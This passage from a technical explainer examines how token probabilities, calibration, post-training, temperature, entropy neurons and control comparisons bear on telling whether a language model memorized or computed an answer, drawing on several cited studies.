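For "168" and "one hundred and sixty-eight", this gives the total of 0.85. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it is usually impossible to list every spelling. One could instead sample many answers and group those with the same meaning, but they consider this noisy. Numbers have few spellings, and a prompt that requires digits reduces them further.

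Whole-answer scores still depend on length. Suppose a model gets each digit right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, and gives the remaining 0.1 to a single wrong digit. The gap between the top two choices is 0.8 at every digit. For the whole number, it is 0.65 with three digits and 0.47 with six, because a longer answer has more digits to get wrong. Six-digit sums would therefore look less certain than three-digit dates, whether or not the model had memorized either.

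No such score exists for the settling layer. A model that writes 168 digit by digit runs through all its layers once for each digit. At layer 12 of the first run, the lens can give a probability for "1", but not for "168". Adding or averaging the three prediction depths would combine the depth for the first digit, which a rough estimate can settle, with the depth for the last digit, which depends on 7 × 4.

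Layers can therefore be compared safely only between answers with the same token structure. The answers should have the same number of tokens, and the tokens compared should be of the same kind, in the same position within the answer and, for numbers, preferably with the same first digit. The products 7 × 24 = 168 and 7 × 26 = 182 meet these conditions in both kinds of model. "New York City" and 168 differ in the kind of token, even in a model that uses three tokens for each.

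## How calibration and post-training change confidence

Scoring whole answers makes gaps comparable between questions, but the gap for one question can still differ widely between two versions of the same model. Alibaba publishes Qwen2.5-7B as a *base model*, which has only learned to continue raw text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which was trained further to follow requests. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested both versions on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The base model got 71.8% right and the tuned model 71.7%, but the tuned model concentrated its probability far more on one option. If a large gap indicated recall, the tuned model would seem to have memorized many more answers, even though it answered no more questions correctly.

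*Post-training* is any training that follows a model's initial training on raw text. Its effect on the gap is easier to understand once we know what confidence a base model learns.

### Why raw text rewards calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct.

Base models tend to be calibrated because of the score that their training minimizes. This score, the *log loss*, is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a certain context continues with "168" in a share $p$ of cases and with one other token in the rest. If the model gives "168" a probability of $q$, its average loss and the slope of that loss are

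$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dq} = -\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$, zero when they are equal and positive when $q$ is above $p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability equals the frequency in that context. If $p$ is 0.9, the average loss is 0.44 at $q = 0.7$, 0.33 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.47 at $q = 0.99$, so both too little and too much confidence raise the loss. The same result holds for more than two continuations, because the average loss equals the entropy of the true frequencies plus the KL divergence between those frequencies and the model's probabilities, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two match.

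Most questions appear too rarely in training text for a model to learn a separate frequency for each. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how a model can become calibrated anyway. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence to 60% on the whole group would reduce its average loss (from 0.696 to 0.673 with two options), even if it learned nothing more about any single question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds such adjustments, which they have only partly proved but which is plausible because the adjustments are simple.

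Log loss does not depend on how a model finds its answer. If a model recalls some answers and computes others, as Llama seems to do with sums, and is right 99% of the time on both, the loss is lowest when it gives both kinds a probability of 0.99. Likewise, the best probability could be 0.6 for both an unreliable memory and an error-prone calculation. A calibrated margin therefore measures how reliable an answer is, not whether it was recalled or computed. An answer counts as right if it matches the training text, so for the small addition models trained on deliberate errors, confidence in a memorized wrong sum lowered the loss just as confidence in a correct one did.

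Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory in over 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

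The exception was maths with written working, where base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the most common sampled answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was often much smaller than its accuracy warranted. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model cannot predict its own final answer before it has done the working, so training has no simple way to adjust its confidence in advance. If a model recalls facts directly but writes out its calculations, its computed answers may therefore look less certain than its recalled ones only because of the written working.

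### The same accuracy with more confidence

Proskurina and colleagues compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They measured the entropy of the probabilities over the listed options, rescaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even split. They also measured the *expected calibration error*, which sorts the answers into ten groups $S_b$ by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

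$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of questions. These are the results on MMLU:

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Answer entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 71.8% | 0.430 | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tuned | 71.7% | 0.131 | 21.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 59.6% | 0.680 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Tuned | 59.7% | 0.328 | 22.3% |
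| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 64.1% | 0.608 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned | 68.4% | 0.457 | 5.9% |

A model's average confidence cannot differ from its accuracy by more than its calibration error, so the base version of Qwen had an average confidence of at most 76.2%. If the tuned version was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was 93.0%.

Memorizing the test questions during post-training probably doesn't explain the tuned models' lower entropy. Memorization would probably have raised their accuracy, but Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, fell from 85.2% to 82.5% while its entropy dropped from 0.268 to 0.076. Entropy also fell on 95% of the CommonsenseQA questions for Qwen, 98% for Mistral and 81% for Llama, which is too many for a few leaked questions to explain.

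Researchers have known of this effect since at least 2023, when OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite that report among the early evidence that post-training damages calibration. They then asked how much of the damage comes from the training itself and how much from the *chat template*, the markup that presents a prompt as a conversation between a user and an assistant. They tested six pairs of models on MMLU, running each tuned model with and without the template. Three of the pairs show the range:

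| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |

These calibration errors are on a different scale from those above because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues included the model's confidence in all four options, not only in its top choice. Averaged over the six pairs, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the error and the template added another 2.7. The template's effect is small, but it changes the probabilities without changing the model's weights, so it cannot have changed what the model has memorized.

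### Rewards push towards certainty

Many post-training methods replace log loss with an objective that favours overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and faces a kind of question on which answer A is right 60% of the time. If it chooses A with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

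Expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer a probability of $q = 1$, whereas log loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Training for reward alone therefore pushes the model towards certainty in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. In practice, developers limit how much each update can change the model, so it may not become fully certain.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned with log loss on example conversations were both better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two responses. The comparison covers only one model family, but it suggests that calibration depends more on the training objective than on whether a model has had further training.

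*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tracked the confidence of Qwen2.5-Math-7B during reinforcement learning on maths problems, where a program checks the final answer and rewards correct ones. With the usual settings, the model's output entropy soon fell to a low level. The probabilities of its correct and incorrect solutions both rose, and the average difference between them narrowed, so its confidence became a poorer guide even to whether an answer was right.

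Entropy also fell on the prompt text, more for maths than for other subjects. A researcher who found unusually low entropy on a maths benchmark after such training might suspect that the benchmark had leaked, when the model had only been trained on other maths problems.

Reinforcement learning does not have to lower entropy. When Jin and colleagues relaxed a limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability, entropy increased. In another run, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest kept improving and overtook the run without the bonus. A model can therefore get better at computing answers without becoming more certain of its output.

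The fall in entropy is still common. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) attributes it to token updates that reduce entropy consistently outweighing those that increase it. These studies mostly report an average over every token the model writes, and *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) cautions that this average mixes reasoning with formatting, successful attempts with failed ones, and long outputs with short ones. A lower average therefore does not show that the gap at the final answer grew. The multiple-choice comparisons are better evidence about that gap because they measure the answer itself.

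### One answer at two temperatures

Temperature can change the gap without any training at all. When a model chooses between two options whose logits differ by $\Delta$, the probability of the leading option at temperature $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/t}}$$

With two options, a logit gap of 4 and a temperature of 1, the leading option has a probability of 0.982. Raising the temperature to 2, which halves the logits, reduces that probability to 0.881 and shrinks the probability gap from 0.96 to 0.76. The leading answer and the computation that produced it stay the same, because the logits are divided after all the model's layers have run.

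Researchers correct overconfidence with *temperature scaling*. They choose the temperature $t$ that brings confidence closest to accuracy on one set of questions, then apply it to others. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did this for a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts images. They tested three kinds of visual question, and fitting one temperature for each was enough to make the model's confidence well calibrated on 2,000 new trials per task. After such a correction, the same threshold will sort answers into "confident" and "unsure" differently, though the model itself is unchanged.

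### Neurons that work like a temperature setting

Models also adjust their confidence internally. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied *entropy neurons*, which are last-layer neurons with large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits.

They work through the final rescaling step, LayerNorm, which divides the activations by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $x$ be the activations without the neuron's contribution and $n$ the vector that the neuron adds. Leaving out some details of the rescaling, the logits are

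$$W_U\,\frac{x+n}{\sigma(x+n)} \approx \frac{W_U\,x}{\sigma(x+n)}$$

The approximation holds because $n$ points in a direction that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps almost to zero. In the smallest GPT-2, about a dozen of the 768 directions are like this. The neuron's output drops out of the numerator but still increases the denominator, which shrinks every logit by the same factor. If it doubled the standard deviation, a logit gap of 4 would become 2, and the leading option's probability would again drop from 0.982 to 0.881.

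Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they gave the smallest GPT-2 the same 100-token passage twice in a row. The model predicted the second half much more confidently, as expected when it can copy, but one entropy neuron limited that confidence. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron apparently works as a hedge, since it slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident mistakes.

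They also identified *token frequency neurons*, which move the output towards or away from the word frequencies in the training text. Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons change the logits of common and rare words by different amounts.

Later research supports the basic mechanism but complicates its interpretation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that switching off three entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the log loss by only 0.1%. However, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that switching off entropy neurons has more effect than switching off random neurons on whether a model answers from its stored knowledge or from the text in the prompt. In that setting, entropy neurons seem to influence which answer the model gives as well as how confident it is.

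Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found little sign that entropy neurons explain the overconfidence of tuned models. The ten clearest entropy neurons were largely the same in base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models. But they compared the neurons' output weights, not how strongly the neurons activate, so post-training could still make the same neurons more or less active.

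The same study offers evidence that post-training changes a model's confidence in its answers but seems to leave many of the underlying facts stored in the same place. Du, Li and colleagues used activation patching to find where the models store simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They replaced activations from a false statement with those from a true one and recorded which layers and positions changed the model's output from "false" to "true". Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 or higher. The maps leave out weaker effects, which may raise the correlations somewhat.

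### What the logit gap tracks

A large logit gap often accompanies a right answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues studied what the gap represents by showing models pairs of shapes or patches and asking, for example, which patch had the higher contrast. Software generated the images with random noise and placement, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger logit gap were still more likely to be right. As the task became easier, the gap grew on correct answers and generally shrank on wrong ones, as one would expect if it reflects the strength of the evidence the model has gathered.

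They then asked which of two cities has the larger population, which depends on stored knowledge. Qwen got only 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons right, but its logit gap behaved as it did in the visual tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence that the gap tracks how strongly an image or the model's memory supports an answer. However, the experiment doesn't test memorized answers, because a model that has stored both populations must still compare them.

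### Confidence in words

Users of closed models often cannot see token probabilities, so they ask the model how sure it is instead. Its reply is not a substitute for the gap between those probabilities. In Proskurina and colleagues' results on a set of school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4% after instruction tuning, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2% and the entropy of its answer probabilities barely changed, from 0.188 to 0.173.

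In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced where a model's stated confidence comes from, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The model estimates its confidence at the first token after its answer, before it has been asked to, and retrieves that estimate later when it writes the rating. When the researchers replaced the activations at that token with those from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. Intervening at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect.

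Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations just after the answer explained 38%. The researchers interpret stated confidence as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. This evaluation might depend partly on whether the model recognized the question, but they did not test that.

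Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Stated confidence can therefore change by this much for reasons unrelated to recall.

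### Comparisons within one model

Comparisons of the gap are safest within one version of a model, with one prompt format and one temperature. For example, Dong and colleagues flagged many more HumanEval problems as leaked for the newer version of ChatGPT than for the older one. More exposure to the problems could explain the increase, but so could post-training that made all the newer version's outputs less varied. Their comparison between HumanEval and newly published problems within a single version avoids this ambiguity.

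Confidence has to be compared at the same temperature because changing the temperature can reverse the confidence ranking of two questions. This can happen if question A has one rival answer and a logit gap of 2, while question B has 20 equally likely rivals and a logit gap of 4.

| Question | Probability gap at temperature 1 | Probability gap at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.96 |
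| B | 0.72 | 0.99 |

At a temperature of 1, the model assigns a higher probability to answer A on one question than to answer B on another. At 0.5, B has the higher probability. The order of the logit gaps doesn't change, because temperature divides every gap by the same number.

Entropy neurons rescale the logits differently for different inputs, so the scale of the logits still varies somewhat at a fixed temperature. These neurons respond strongly to repeated text, so the prompts for recalled and computed answers should contain similar amounts of text that the model could copy.

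The two groups being compared should also be matched for accuracy. A model that is calibrated on both will then have the same average confidence in each, because that average equals its accuracy, and researchers will learn nothing about recall from the comparison. If average confidence still differs, the model must be miscalibrated on at least one group. Memorization could cause this, as could post-training that raised confidence more in one subject than in another. If the developer has released the base model, researchers can repeat the comparison on it to see whether the difference existed before post-training.

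## Comparing confidence with text and questions the model has not seen

Even within one version of a model, researchers need to compare a confidence score with the model's confidence on similar material that it cannot have memorized. Otherwise, they may mistake text that is easy to predict for text that the model has memorized.

In a deliberately extreme test, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (*Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, 2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data word for word. It repeated 70.1% of them exactly, along with 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training data ended. The model was copying from the prompt in both cases, so the 70.1% figure is not evidence of memorization.

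### A threshold set by unseen text

In a more realistic experiment, Cooper and colleagues tested the base version of the same model on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 *controls* from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would write the entire true continuation, either 10 or 50 tokens long, if it chose among its 40 most probable tokens at each step.

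The controls set the threshold. If there are $N$ controls and the researchers accept a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the threshold $\tau$ is the $K$th-highest control score, where

$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor$$

With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, $K$ is 5, so a passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest control. An unseen passage chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of being counted as memorized is therefore at most 5 in 5,001, whatever the distribution of scores. Peakedness has no such guarantee because it uses one default threshold for every kind of question.

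Cooper and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence by how many orders of magnitude a score lies above the threshold:

$$\Delta = \log_{10}\frac{\text{score}}{\tau}$$

The thresholds for the two lengths were extremely different, as two invented scores show.

| Continuation | Threshold | Example score | Margin $\Delta$ | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0000089 | 0.001 | 2.05 | 0.87 |
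| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 0.9 | −0.02 | 0.99 |

The 50-token continuation scores about 112 times the threshold even though it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, while the 10-token continuation has a 9 in 10 chance and scores below the threshold. The 10-token continuation also has the higher average probability per token. A fixed minimum for average confidence, like the one in LogitTrace's definition of memorization, would therefore wrongly rank it above the 50-token continuation.

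The thresholds differ because unseen text is seldom predictable for 50 tokens in a row. In 89.6% of the 50-token controls, at least one of the true tokens was outside the model's top 40, which makes the score exactly zero. This happened in only 41.1% of the 10-token controls, and a few of the others had continuations that were almost certain.

The difference also matters when researchers count exact matches. When the model always chose its top token, it reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token continuations from its training data, and the false-positive rate from the controls was 1.84%. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The model had memorized at least 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the 10-token ones, based on the thresholds in the table and after subtracting the 0.1% expected from unseen text.

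These results depend on the quality of the controls, and a late publication date does not guarantee that a text is new. Twelve of the 5,000 controls turned out to contain text from the training data. Their high scores had raised the threshold, and removing them increased the estimate for 50-token continuations at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. Poorly matched controls may instead lead to too low a threshold and too high an estimate. For example, entries from 2024 may describe events missing from the training data, which would make them harder to predict than older entries even if the model had memorized neither.

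The test separates the effect of exposure from ordinary predictability, but it doesn't show whether the model recalled an answer or computed it. For example, a passage containing a table that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit might pass because few of the controls contain such a table, even though the model could calculate every entry. Such cases are rare overall if the controls are well matched. About 2.74% of the 50-token continuations passed, while only 0.1% would be expected to pass without exposure. These overall rates are little help in judging the conversion table, which researchers would have to compare with unseen tables of the same kind.

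### Memorized passages with tiny probabilities

Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books with Llama 3.1 70B, comparing four books from its training data with later books by the same authors. For example, the control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They removed text that the newer books quote from older sources, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", then used the highest remaining score as the threshold.

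For 50-token continuations, the thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. Even the highest threshold corresponds to an average probability of only 0.38 per token. Passages above the threshold covered just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a little over half of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only one passage from the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, passed. When the researchers required scores at least 100,000 times the threshold, coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* fell only to 55.6%.

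Each threshold is based on a single control book, so these results have no known false-positive rate, but the margins are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain most of them. The results also show that a low absolute probability is weak evidence against memorization. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once, and only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. Repeated sampling would miss most of the text that the comparison identifies.

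### Comparisons with other prefixes and other models

The most direct control for a particular text is a model that did not train on it. *Counterfactual memorization* is the difference between the average score of models trained with a text $x$ and that of models trained without it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{with } x}[\text{score}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{without } x}[\text{score}(x)]$$

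Training several large models for every text would be far too expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, keep the same model and change the text before the ending. In their example, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder, not because it has memorized the sentence. They therefore divide the probability of an ending $s$ after its own prefix $p$ by its average probability after $c$ random prefixes $q_i$ from the training data:

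$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the ending is about as likely after any other text. A sequence counts as memorized if both the ratio and the original probability exceed their thresholds.

The researchers checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization in a small GPT-2 model. They chose 50 sequences ending in a name, retrained the model without each one in turn, and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two measures. They then applied the method to Meta's Llama and OPT model families with 5,000 random prefixes. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized by probability alone failed the ratio test.

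That range depends heavily on the threshold for the ratio, which Tiwari and colleagues set from a short list of predictable sentences such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". They treat these sentences as examples of generalization, but a model has probably memorized such phrases, as it has common idioms. The failed sequences may therefore include well-known phrases that the model recalls, along with endings it could predict without having seen the sequence.

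The ratio is even less suitable for computed answers. Suppose a model calculates that 7 times 24 is 168 and gives the answer a probability of 0.90. After random passages from the web, the average probability of "168" might be 0.0001. The ratio would be 9,000, which suggests strong memorization, but it shows only that the answer depends on the question. Copying words from earlier in the text can also produce a high ratio. One of the highest ratios that Tiwari and colleagues list, 4,052, is for a line of markup that ends in "South Atlantic Sea Zone". The words "Sea Zone" appear earlier in the line, so the model may have copied part of the ending.

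Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, keep the prefix and change the model. They compare the model they are testing with a reference model that knows the same subject but has had less exposure to the particular text. For each token $x_t$, the *excess log-likelihood* is

$$\omega_t = \ln p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \ln p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

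In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models would predict "is" with confidence, so the excess for that word is close to zero. Only a model that had seen the number would give its digits a high probability, so the digits would have a large excess.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues calculated the excess with a pair of Pythia 2.8B models and used it to predict which tokens became more probable when the larger Pythia 6.9B was trained on a text. The AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.48 for the model's own confidence, where 0.5 is chance. High confidence therefore did not indicate which predictions depended most on training on the text. This is partly because the test measured gains in probability, and a token that the model would have predicted with near certainty anyway has little probability left to gain.

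A positive excess is weak evidence of memorization by itself. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, between 47% and 94% of tokens had a positive excess, usually a small one. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a large excess at a single token may reflect legitimate learning. If the target model gives 168 a probability of 0.90 and the reference gives it 0.05, the excess is ln 18, or about 2.9. The target may have memorized the product, or it may be better at multiplication. If the reference could multiply equally well, the excess would be near zero for a computed answer, but it might also be near zero for a memorized one, because the reference would reach 168 by calculation.

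### Comparing candidates with their corpus frequencies

Another control is the training text itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, introduced a method called STIM, which tests whether a model's preferences follow the frequencies in its training data. For each token in a written solution, they take the model's 20 most probable candidates $x_i$. They then count how often each candidate follows the same preceding words $w$ in the training data. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

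$$\text{STIM}_{\text{local}} = \rho\bigl(P(x_i \mid \text{context}),\ f(w, x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $w$ is the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that occurs in the data together with the token the model chose. Two other scores are based on how often the candidates occur alongside influential words from the question or from earlier in the solution.

In one example, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for the "5" was 0.81, while the score based on the question was 0.03. Li and colleagues conclude that the model followed a common phrase instead of counting.

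Across four kinds of task, the local score was the highest of the three for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens. The token with the highest overall score in each faulty step was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a random choice. The scores therefore help locate errors, although the highest-scoring token was usually not the mistake.

Li and colleagues describe this kind of influence as memorization, but it differs from recalling a particular answer. A model could follow general word frequencies without having stored the question, much as digit-by-digit models favour a first digit of 1.

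The correlation also ignores the size of the probability gap. Suppose a model computes 168 and gives it a probability of 0.98, although 168 is the rarest of the 20 candidates in the training data. The other 19 candidates share the remaining 0.02 in exact order of frequency. In the ranking by frequency, 168 moves down 19 places and each of the others moves up one, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(19^2 + 19 \times 1^2)}{20\,(20^2 - 1)} \approx 0.71$$

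This correlation is close to the one in the fruit example, but here the model's answer went against the frequencies. The high correlation comes entirely from the alternatives to which the model gave almost no probability.

### Fresh questions of the same form

A control for recalled answers has to include questions that the model can answer by computation. Researchers can apply Cooper and colleagues' test to such questions by scoring the correct answers. If $c_i$ are the scores of $N$ fresh questions and $s$ is the score of the question under suspicion, then

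$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : c_i \ge s\}}{N + 1}$$

Suppose the answer to a suspected question has a probability of 0.90, and 30 of 99 fresh questions score at least as high. Then $\hat{p}$ is 0.31, so the confidence is unremarkable for questions of that kind. If none of the 99 scores as high, $\hat{p}$ is 0.01, which would be good evidence that the model treats the suspected question differently.

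The fresh questions must resemble the suspected one in subject, difficulty and form of answer. The leaked and clean benchmarks in the LogitTrace experiments did not match in this way. It is impossible to be sure that a question similar to 7 times 24 is fresh, because there are only 810 products of a one-digit and a two-digit number and the training data may contain them all. Larger numbers or newly written word problems would work better.

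If the model is more confident in the suspected answer than in its answers to perfectly matched fresh questions, exposure has probably helped it, though familiar wording might have helped it calculate the answer rather than recall it. Similar confidence doesn't rule out memorization, even with a perfect match, because a model that computes the fresh answers with a confidence of 0.95 could recall the suspected answer with the same confidence. The model may also be able to either recall or compute the suspected answer, and the score isn't enough to tell which it did.

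### Editing and rephrasing questions

Changing a question can make recall and computation give different answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used this approach on school-level maths problems in 11 languages. They tested three Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They prevented the models from writing out reasoning and kept the questions that a model still answered correctly in at least one of ten attempts.

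They then made two changes. In one version of each question, they altered a single number so that the old answer should no longer be right. In the other, they rephrased and reordered the text without changing the answer. These are the results in English:

| Model size | Number changed, old answer returned: no working | Number changed, old answer returned: with working | Rephrased, correct: no working | Rephrased, correct: with working |
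|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

Results varied between languages. In Swahili, when the 7-billion-parameter model answered without showing its working, it gave the old answer to 52% of the edited questions and got only 45% of the rephrased ones right.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorized the problems but mostly recomputed the answers. The low rate of old answers is evidence against a model that simply recognizes a problem and ignores its numbers. The rate may even exaggerate such recall, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. If the 32-billion-parameter model answered all of those correctly, it returned an outdated answer to about 24% of the rest:

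$$\frac{0.32 - 0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.24$$

Some of these could be coincidences, since the model had ten attempts and the old answer may be a plausible mistake. The results with written working suggest the same. In that setting, the model got 99% of the rephrased questions right, so it could evidently solve them, but it still gave the old answer to 20% of the edited ones.

However, a model that avoids the old answer may have guessed rather than calculated the new one. The main results measure how often the model repeated the old answer, not how often it found the correct new one. Even a correct new answer does not show how the model answered the original question, because it might recall the answer when the numbers match the original and calculate only when they differ.

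The rephrased questions are weaker evidence. A stored answer may survive rephrasing, which is why Dong and colleagues designed their method to detect variants of leaked questions as well as exact copies. Failure is ambiguous too, because the researchers selected questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. If a model has a 7% chance of success per attempt, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts only about 52% of the time:

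$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52$$

Such a question could easily pass the first test and fail the second even if its wording stayed the same. Asking the original questions again would show how much of the fall to 81% came from rephrasing.

Edits can also make a problem harder. Li and colleagues rewrote school-level problems with larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers, which are rarer in training text. OLMo 2's accuracy when it wrote out its working fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. They interpret this as reliance on memorization, but the new versions also require harder arithmetic, so a model that had memorized nothing could show the same kind of decline.

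A more informative experiment would edit both leaked and new problems in the same way and measure the probability of the old answer. Suppose a leaked problem asks how many pencils are in 7 boxes of 24, and the edited version has 26 per box. Calculation now gives 182, while recall of the original gives 168. If the model gives 168 a probability of 0.20 after the edit, but gives the old answers to comparable new problems only 0.02, the difference is

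$$\ln\frac{0.20}{0.02} \approx 2.3$$

Similar arithmetic mistakes should affect both groups, so an average difference of this size across many problems would be strong evidence that the model had stored the old answers. The model could still choose 182 every time, by a large margin over 168. It would then have both a memory of the original answer and a working calculation, and researchers would still have to intervene in its computation to learn which one produced 168 on the original question.
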